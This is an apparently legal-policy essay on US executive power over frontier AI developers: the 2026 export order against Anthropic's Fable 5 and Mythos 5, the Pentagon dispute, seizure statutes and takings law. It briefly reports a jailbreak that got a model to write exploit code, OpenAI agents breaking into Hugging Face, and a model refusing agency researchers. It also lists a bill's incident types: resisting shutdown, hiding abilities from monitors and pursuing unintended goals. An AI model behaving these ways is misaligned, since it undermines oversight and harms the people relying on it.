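The Trump administration put an export restriction on a frontier model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

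Two weeks later the department partly relented, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) puts their number at more than 100 American organisations and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the permission also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees.

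Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes his letter as covering any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", including deemed exports. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return to all its foreign partners, even though it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government over which partners should have the model.

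### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out. By his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. He described the order as a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). When he lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

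Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company added that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so requiring a recall over one like this would halt nearly all new releases.

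In its account of 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the report sound somewhat more serious. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

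The safeguard may have failed, as the government said, and still let through only trivial material, as Anthropic said. Outsiders could not settle the matter, because the government published no technical evidence and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were very strong. That would weaken the case for an emergency, though it is the company's report of their opinion.

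The government's choice of target also drew suspicion. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. A judge who saw the order as punishment would probably give less weight to the government's security claims.

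### Whether using a model exports it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter rather than claiming inherent power. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a given export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department had never used one so broadly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

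Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. The first was a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality, and he did not say what military-intelligence use he feared. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This provision fits the case better, but a control on a technology still applies only if there is an export.

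A company exports model weights if it sends the file abroad. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. Giving the file to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco without permanent residency would count as sending it to Canada. Both legal analyses accept this. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving an employee access to them is probably a release.

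This theory applies to the wrong people if the concern is a jailbreak. A control on the weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to repair the safeguards.

To cut off customers, the department had to treat using the model as receiving its technology. Harvard Law Review considers that interpretation strained. A customer gets an answer but sees neither the weights nor the model's design. The department explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. It had also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside the export rules.

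The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. If the answers let a rival rebuild much of the model's ability, the government could argue that selling them gradually transfers the technology.

The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code. Distillation looks similar. The comparison would be less convincing if distillation turned out to be much cheaper or more complete than reverse engineering, but the rule depends on what the company has released,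 not on what a determined customer might reconstruct.

A different theory avoids the problem by treating a model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If a model tells a user in a restricted country how to build such an item, the explanation may need a licence. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which models from four leading American developers each produced information that would probably be controlled under the separate rules on arms exports. The testers asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, and did not build anything to check whether the instructions worked.

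That evidence would support limits on certain answers, but Lutnick's order required a licence for the two models as a whole, without naming any kind of answer or the controlled item it would help someone make. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to defend such a broad ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The case would then depend on whether the jailbreak showed that the filters were unreliable.

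### What Congress and the agencies had done about weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a more direct approach and would have added the weights of advanced closed models to the government's list of controlled items. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. When the department wanted to restrict Fable thirteen months later, it had no listing for model weights to enforce and had to rely on a letter to one company.

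The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use, since foreign customers of American online software have traditionally needed no export licence. A government lawyer could fairly answer that legislators often spell out a power that an agency already has, and that one chamber's vote does not change a statute. Still, the vote is awkward for a president who claims inherent power, because he could hardly say that Congress had overlooked the problem.

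The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 might have been an alternative basis for the Fable order. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, it would have been an even weaker basis, in part because Congress exempted informational materials from it.

### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports its claim that losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion argued that AI moves too fast for it ever to make up the progress it lost while the model was off. Its main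 legal argument, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), was that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

*Legion Legaltech v. United States* ended before a court could decide whether that was right. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that the company dropped its claims after access returned. The case therefore set no precedent, and the department could send another developer a similar letter.

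A ruling for Legion would have limited the export statute but might not have addressed inherent power, because Lutnick was claiming, in Jackson's terms, to act with Congress's authority. If a judge had found that the statute did not cover online access, the government might have argued that the president could order the same thing himself. *Youngstown* would then have mattered, but the government never had to make that argument.

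The government showed how much it could achieve before anyone reached a judge. It used one letter to remove a product that Anthropic said had gone out to hundreds of millions of people. By the end of the month, the company had promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, a share of its computing power for government tests, and staff to work on the government's priorities. Anthropic described some of this as continuing earlier cooperation, so the letter may not explain all of these promises. Without receiving such a letter, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit its 26 June preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

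On 18 June, members of Congress told Lutnick in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) that his order appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. Lutnick withdrew the order before Congress had time to pass a law about it. If a president restricts a model for only a few weeks, the restriction may often end before Congress can respond.

### Stopping a transfer and taking possession

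The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed Truman to stop American steel from leaving the country in 1952, but it gave him no authority to run the mills. Similarly, a developer barred from exporting its model's weights still owns the model, decides how to improve it and sells it at home, and the government does not get a copy for its own use.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but lets him take ownership only of property belonging to foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack on the United States. An American developer's weights would not qualify. A president who cited foreign-affairs power to seize them would be claiming more power over a loyal American company than Congress has given him over most foreign companies.

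Still, an order aimed abroad can have considerable effects at home. Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A longer ban on foreign staff could cripple a developer that depends on foreign researchers, without any official entering its offices. If officials knew that an order would have these effects, a court could reasonably treat it as a domestic measure and require the government to show domestic authority for it.

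If a president learned that a spy inside a developer was about to send the weights to China that night, an order to cut the connection would have a good chance of surviving in court even without a statute, because Justice Burton left open what a president could do about a threatened attack and the order would take nothing from the company. An order requiring the developer to meet military security standards from then on would be harder to justify, since Congress could write those standards. If the president instead moved the weights to a government vault and let officials decide who could use them, he would have taken possession of the company's main asset. His purpose would be to keep them from China, just as Truman's purpose in seizing the mills was to arm the troops in Korea.

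## What Congress has said about taking over technology companies

A president who seized an AI developer without statutory authority would have a better chance in court if Congress had never dealt with the subject (Jackson's second category) than if it had refused him the power (the third category). Truman fell into the third category because Congress had rejected a seizure power in 1947 and enacted other procedures instead. Congress has held no comparable vote on AI, but it has passed several laws on when a president may commandeer a company's products or plant. Lawyers could argue either that those laws implicitly deny him the power to seize an AI developer or that they leave the question open.

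### The vote of 1947

Telephone and coal strikes in the winter of 1946 pushed Congress to decide how the government should handle stoppages that threatened the whole country. The president's wartime power to seize plants ended on 31 December that year. While Congress was writing the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, the House rejected, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the president seize any industry where a stoppage endangered public health or security. Senator Robert Taft told the Senate that his committee had also considered a general seizure power, but preferred that Congress pass a special law when an emergency called for one. Congress then enacted the bill over Truman's veto.

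In his concurrence, which FindLaw reproduces, Frankfurter gave this history nearly the force of a statute. He wrote that Congress had in effect told the president "You may not seize" and had told him to come back and ask if a particular crisis required it. The Korean War did not change that, since Truman asked for other powers after it began, most of which Congress granted, but never asked for the power to seize. Frankfurter also refused to read that power into the Defense Production Act, because Congress had deliberately withheld it three years before passing the Act.

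Frankfurter then looked at the seizure powers Congress had granted, at least sixteen since 1916, all with limits. Congress gave the power for a fixed period or a defined emergency, or repealed it soon afterwards. It often allowed seizure only after the owner had refused to supply the government, and it usually set out how the government would pay. He concluded that Congress thought seizure so drastic that it carefully limited the power whenever it granted it.

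In Frankfurter's view, a president can also gain authority from custom if presidents have followed a "systematic, unbroken" practice that Congress has long known about and never questioned. Taft's withdrawal of the oil lands belonged to such a practice, but the industrial seizures did not. President Wilson claimed statutory authority for all eleven of his seizures. Roosevelt made twelve before Congress gave him a new seizure law in June 1943. Existing statutes covered three of them, and six came after Congress had declared war. The remaining three all took place between June and December 1941. A president who claimed a custom of seizing AI developers would have to rely on the same three seizures.

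Frankfurter expressly left two situations undecided: a seizure on which no legislation had any bearing, and a short, openly temporary seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A president's lawyer would want to fit an AI case into one or both, though Frankfurter did not suggest that the president would win either.

### What the Defense Production Act still allows

Officials turn first to the Defense Production Act when they want something from an AI company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act's first title contains two kinds of power. A president can give defence orders priority, so that an agency gets access to a model before other customers do. Officials use this power routinely, including for software. He can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and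 facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's court of appeals, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since.

The Act already contained an allocation power in 1952, yet Black found no statute from which a power to seize the mills could fairly be implied. This weakens the argument a government lawyer might make today, that allocating a facility includes taking it over.

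The Act's second title allowed a president to requisition property, but under conditions that Truman's lawyers found too slow to meet. Congress let that title lapse in 1953. Geoghegan wrote in 2023 that the Act allows a president to requisition any product with a possible military use, but that power had ended seventy years earlier. The Korean War was ending and the need had passed, so the lapse is not strong evidence that Congress disapproves of seizure. It does fit the pattern Frankfurter described, though, in which Congress grants the power for an emergency and then withdraws it.

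Congress had last extended the rest of the Defense Production Act through September 2026. CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production* that the Trump administration was still invoking the Act in October, to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that an ever-wider definition of national defence has turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The wider definition makes it easier to bring AI within the Act. President Biden had already used a different title of the Act, on gathering information, to make developers report on their training runs. Neither the wider definition nor Biden's use of the Act restored the power to requisition.

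### The Pentagon's demand of February 2026

Anthropic signed its $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, on terms that barred the two disputed uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Amodei on 24 February and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic agreed to the department's terms by that Friday.

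Rozenshtein's analysis of the threat depends on whether the government wanted an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, its lawyers would say that the weights and abilities were unchanged, that only the terms of sale differed, and that the allocation power lets a president set those terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version of Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

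If the government instead wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, the result would look much more like a new product, because retraining changes the weights. Some agencies believe the Act can force a company to make things it does not ordinarily supply, but Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. A Commerce Department regulation also lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

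The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders. The Defense Production Act expressly authorises some compulsion, so the government would have a stronger legal basis for an order against an AI developer. Even a successful order would leave the company under its owners' control, with its own staff doing the work.

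No court tested the threat, because the administration changed course. On Friday 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that within one week the government had treated Claude as both indispensable and too dangerous to keep. They call this close to "the beginning of a partial nationalization" of the industry. That is an overstatement if the designation only stops the government and its suppliers from buying Anthropic's products, since the government acquires nothing. But Hegseth's announcement also forbade military contractors, including Anthropic's computing suppliers Amazon and Google, to do any business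 with the company. By contrast, Congress passed a law to impose comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei.

The formal determination of 3 March cited two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the part based on a military purchasing law and also found unconstitutional retaliation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the part based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

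Much of the difference came from the statutes' wording. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the purchasing law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers a risk from "any person". The appeals court therefore did not require hostile intent. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

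Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

If the ruling stands, it suggests that some judges will read security statutes broadly enough for a president to get much of what he wants from an AI developer without claiming inherent power. The majority excused the department's failure to follow the notice procedure in the 2018 Act as harmless error, and a president who had skipped a procedure would cite that. But the government was choosing suppliers under a statute that allowed it to exclude companies. Missing a step in such a statute is a much smaller defect than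 taking someone's property without any statute.

### Plants that refuse an order

One surviving statute lets a president take possession of a private plant. Congress enacted it in the Selective Service Act of 1948, and it is now section 3816 of Title 50 of the United States Code. According to FindLaw's text, the president may order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic programme. The company must give the order priority and fill it on time. If it refuses, or fails to deliver the right kind or quality, the president may take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and run it to make what he ordered. The government pays a fair rental, and anyone who wilfully refuses the order faces up to three years in prison.

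An AI model does not fit these terms well. Access to a model over the internet is a service, and section 3816 does not mention services, although the Defense Production Act does. A copy of the model's weights is closer to an article, if a court would treat a file as one. The requirement about the armed forces is less of an obstacle, because it concerns what Congress has authorised the government to buy, not who else uses the product, and steel companies also had many civilian customers.

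The section would also delay a large order. For any order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait through sixty days of session. An order as large as Anthropic's contract would be eight times that threshold. The section also lets either house block the order by resolution. That power probably did not survive *INS v. Chadha*, but a court might still enforce the notice and the wait.

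Congress gave the president a similar power for wartime in section 4882 of Title 10. According to Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 10*, it applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" and covers products a company usually makes or can make. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* summarises the plants covered as those able to make arms, ammunition, parts or other military supplies. A president might argue that the fighting with Iran in 2026 met the war requirement, but he would still have to persuade a court that an AI company's offices or data centre are such a plant.

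The phrase "capable of being produced" in section 4882 also weakens the government's argument about retraining under the Defense Production Act. The phrase plainly lets a president order something a company has not made before, which seems to strengthen Baker's point that Congress would have said so in the Defense Production Act if it had meant the same there.

| Statute | What a president may do | An existing model | A retrained model |
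|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, first title | Put defence orders first, compel contracts, allocate goods and services | Fits for priority access; disputed if he drops the maker's terms | Doubtful, because it looks like a new product |
| Defense Production Act, second title | Requisition or condemn property | Lapsed in 1953 | Lapsed in 1953 |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | Order articles for the armed forces and take the plant of a company that refuses | Doubtful, because a model may not be an "article" | Same doubt, though the section covers the "kind or quality" ordered |
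| 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | Do much the same in war or when war is imminent | Doubtful, for similar reasons | Wording covers new products, but the other doubts remain |

All these powers concern supply. A president could try to use them to get more of a model for the armed forces, but not to stop a model he thought too dangerous to run, because even section 3816 lets him operate a seized facility only to produce what he ordered.

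### Bills to stop a dangerous model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026 to fill part of that gap. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that this came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. They would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

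- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- the system hides its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The secretary could inspect the company but not take possession of it or its model. He would also have to wait for an incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that an attack by agents taking a hacking test did not count as an incident.

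Before this bill, Moran had proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act in June, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced a FRONTIER AI Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Trahan told the publication that Congress was "struggling to keep up". Sanders's proposed tax is closer to nationalisation because it would transfer company stock, but it would do so through an act of Congress and would not let a president seize a developer at will.

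These proposals are weak evidence of what Congress has refused. Bills fail because members disagree, run out of time or care more about something else. Some members may also see no need to vote because they think the president already has the power. Partly for that reason, the Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) against drawing conclusions from a proposal that never became law. The 1947 amendment was different because members debated a seizure power, voted on it and then enacted a law that provided other remedies instead. Frankfurter relied on that whole sequence. If Lieu and Moran's bill dies in committee, an AI developer will have no comparable record to show a court.

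### Silence or a closed list

The president's lawyers would argue that Congress, which had legislated on steel, has been silent about AI. Since 1948, a clause in what is now Section 3816 has let the president require steel producers to reserve part of their output for military orders and take the plant of any that refuse. No clause names AI models. The 1947 vote concerned strikes, and the surviving seizure statutes concern things made in plants and mines. The lawyers would also quote *Dames & Moore*, where the Court said that Congress cannot anticipate every action a president may need to take, and that its failure to authorise one does not imply disapproval, especially in matters of national security. On this view, the seizure belongs in the second category.

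The developer's lawyers would answer that Congress has listed the ways a president may take a private business, and that taking over an AI developer at will is not among them. Jackson put Truman in the third category without finding a law that expressly forbade the seizure. It was enough that Congress had "not left seizure of private property an open field". Section 3816 applies to companies in any industry that have a suitable plant or facility, and Congress attached conditions about orders, refusals and payment. Those conditions would mean little if a president could ignore them by citing the Constitution.

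Whether a model counts as an "article" under section 3816 is an awkward question for both sides. If the government says it does, the statute covers the developer, and the government has to explain why the president did not follow it. If the developer says it doesn't, it escapes a compulsory order but helps the government argue that Congress has never dealt with models. The developer's problem is easier to answer, because it can argue that Congress allowed the seizure of some facilities on strict conditions and meant all others to be safe. But a judge might find that a lot to infer from a law written in 1948.

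The purpose of the seizure probably matters more than the definition of an article. Jackson sorted the statutes by purpose: two of the three policies he identified dealt with supplying the government, and the other with protecting the general economy from strikes. If a president takes a developer because it will not sell to the Pentagon on his terms, he falls in Jackson's third category, because Congress has covered government supply in detail. He has a better claim to the second category if he takes the developer because its model is out of control, since no statute now provides a procedure for that danger. Even then, he would still have to find the power in the Constitution, without the help of a settled practice of the kind Frankfurter required.

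### Votes that would change the answer

Enacting Lieu and Moran's bill would do most to weaken a president's claim where it is now strongest, when a model is dangerous. Congress would have provided a way to stop the model, with review by a court, and a president who took the company instead would resemble Truman, who seized the steel mills rather than use the Taft-Hartley Act. The president could still argue that Congress had not provided for a danger that had not yet become an incident. Amodei was still asking for a power to halt models on 30 November, four months after Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

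An amendment giving the president power to seize a developer would more closely match what happened in 1947. If either house voted it down and Congress then passed the bill with a milder remedy, the developer would have almost exactly the legislative record that Frankfurter used. A member could force such a vote on the annual defence policy bill. In early November 2026 the House had passed its version, but the Senate was stuck after a motion to begin debate failed in July, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. When the Defense Production Act comes up for renewal, a member could also propose bringing back its requisition title and extending it to model weights.

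If Congress adopted such a proposal, a president who met its conditions would fall within Jackson's first category and would no longer need inherent power. Congress could also approve a seizure afterward, as it did with some of Lincoln's acts. A president who had no time to ask Congress first could improve his position by ordering that the seizure end on a set date unless Congress voted to continue it. Truman's order had no such date, and Frankfurter left open whether one would have made a difference.

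## Whether an order to pause training is a seizure

A president who remembers how the steel seizure ended might leave an AI developer's offices alone and simply order it to stop training. His lawyers would then argue that he had seized nothing. That argument has some value, because the power Congress rejected in 1947 was a power to seize, and it has never voted on a power to halt a training run. But the word "seizure" merges three legal questions, and an order can survive one of them and fail another:

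- **Power.** Did the president have authority to give the order? This is what *Youngstown* decided about the mills. If he had none, a court can forbid officials to enforce the order.
- **Taking.** Does the order take private property, so that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation? If it does, a lawful order stands and the government pays.
- **Fourth Amendment seizure.** The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court defined a seizure of property as "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of it. If an order does that, a court asks whether the interference was reasonable.

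Geoghegan, in The New Republic, answers the steel case partly by saying that his plan would not take property. That conflates whether the president has the power to act with whether the action is a taking. The steel companies won because Truman had no authority to seize the mills, whether or not he paid for them.

### A closed mine and an occupied one

Two cases from the Second World War show what the Court does and does not count as a taking. In 1942 the country was short of copper and copper miners. The War Production Board, which managed the war economy, had already cut gold mines off from new machinery because it considered gold inessential. On 8 October it ordered all but the small gold mines to close, giving operators seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty to stop everything except maintenance. It hoped that equipment and miners would move to the copper mines, but few miners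 did. The board revoked the order in June 1945, and the owners later sued for their losses.

The mine owners lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton wrote that the government had not occupied, used or taken physical possession of the mines, and that it "had no need for the gold or the gold mines". He saw no difference between ordering an owner to close and ordering him not to use his equipment, since either would shut the mine. He added that temporary wartime limits on business are insignificant compared with the uncompensated loss of life in war.

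By contrast, on 1 May 1943 Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take over coal mines threatened by a strike. Mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!" The government kept the Pewee Coal Company's mine until 12 October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices agreed that the seizure was a taking.

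The justices divided five to four over the money. Pewee's mine had lost $36,128.96 during those months, and the lower court had awarded $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation, mainly to a wage increase that a federal board had ordered. Black and three colleagues would have made the government bear all the losses of any business it runs, as a private owner does. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote for the award, thought the government should bear only the losses its own acts had caused. The disagreement would matter a great deal to a president who took over an AI developer with billions of dollars in computing bills.

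A training pause looks more like the gold case. The government wants an activity to stop, and the company keeps its chips, its weights and its staff. It can also still sell its existing models, whereas a closed gold mine earned nothing. But the gold order came in the middle of a world war, and Burton relied on that.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the Court had let a formality decide the case. In his view, the government had got everything it wanted from the mines by removing their workers, so it should not have mattered whether it took physical possession. He would have treated the order as if officials had occupied the mines and left them idle. A developer could reasonably make the same argument about a pause, since stopping the work would be the whole purpose of the order, but the majority rejected that argument in the mining case.

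### How long a temporary ban can last

The leading modern case on temporary bans arose from limits on building around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. Construction was washing more soil and nutrients into the lake, and the resulting algae were spoiling its clear water. A regional agency halted nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a plan. It missed its deadlines, replaced the first ban with a stricter one, and kept some owners from building for 32 months, about as long as the gold mines had been shut.

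In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that any order depriving land of all economic use, however briefly, is automatically a taking. Six justices rejected that rule. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court must consider the property as a whole, including the years after a ban ends, and that land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted". The length of a ban is one factor among several, and a ban of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism" but is not automatically a taking. If the government physically takes possession of property, however, it must pay no matter how short the occupation.

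Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that a temporary ban can easily be extended. Including the later court orders, he calculated that the ban had lasted almost six years, much longer than the supposedly permanent ban for which the Court had required compensation in 1992. A president who renewed a 30-day pause every month would face the same objection.

### Idle chips and a lost lead

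Computing is the easiest cost of a 30-day pause to calculate. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips at $3 an hour each. They cost $3.6 million a day, or $108 million over the month, even if they sit idle. The developer could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers or by subletting them. The gold-mine owners could also sell or rent out some of their machinery, and the Court still held that the government owed them nothing for the income they lost. So a large bill for idle chips would not by itself make the pause a taking.

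The lost lead is a harder problem for the government, because Stevens's reasoning fits land better than AI. Buyers at Lake Tahoe kept their lots for an average of 25 years before building. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, one justice supposed that a year's ban might cut the land's value by 5 or 10 per cent. An AI developer plans in months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 89 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, a rival that kept working through a 30-day pause would end it with models able to complete tasks about 26 per cent longer, and lifting the pause would not restore the developer's position.

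The government would answer that the Fifth Amendment protects a company's property, and a lead over competitors isn't property. I expect that answer to prevail in most cases, but it is harder to defend if the president stops one company and lets its rivals continue. The Court in the Tahoe case was reassured that a general ban is less likely to single out a few owners, whereas an order to one developer deliberately singles it out.

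These cases suggest that a court would probably not call a 30-day pause a taking. There is a real chance that it would call a pause a taking if the order targeted one company and lasted a year or more.

### Why an order that costs nothing can still be unlawful

Burton treated whether the government owed compensation as a separate question from whether it had authority to act. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's gold-mine opinion, he wrote that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, and he cited *Youngstown*. He also described the closing order as lawful regulation. The order cited a wartime law on allocating scarce materials and threatened fines or prison for anyone who wilfully disobeyed. A president who halts training on inherent power alone can cite the case to show that no compensation is owed, but not to show that he has authority to give the order.

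Black's test in the steel case covers more than takings. Black wrote that Congress can authorise the taking of private property and, in the same passage, that it can regulate relations between employers and workers, both of which are lawmaking. An order that limits what private companies may compute on their own machines sets a rule for private conduct, even if no government official enters the building.

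Without a statute, the order would also be hard to enforce. Only Congress can make disobedience a crime, so a developer that ignored the order would face no penalty under it. To enforce the pause, officials would have to cut the power or take control of the machines. Either step would be a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, and the developer's taking claim would begin to resemble Pewee's.

Avoiding the label "seizure" does help the president with other members of the 1952 majority. Frankfurter's argument from the 1947 vote doesn't obviously cover a brief halt, and Douglas's argument about who can pay for a seizure doesn't apply if a pause requires no compensation. But Douglas also joined Black's opinion, and neither justice suggested that a president may issue any order that costs the government little enough.

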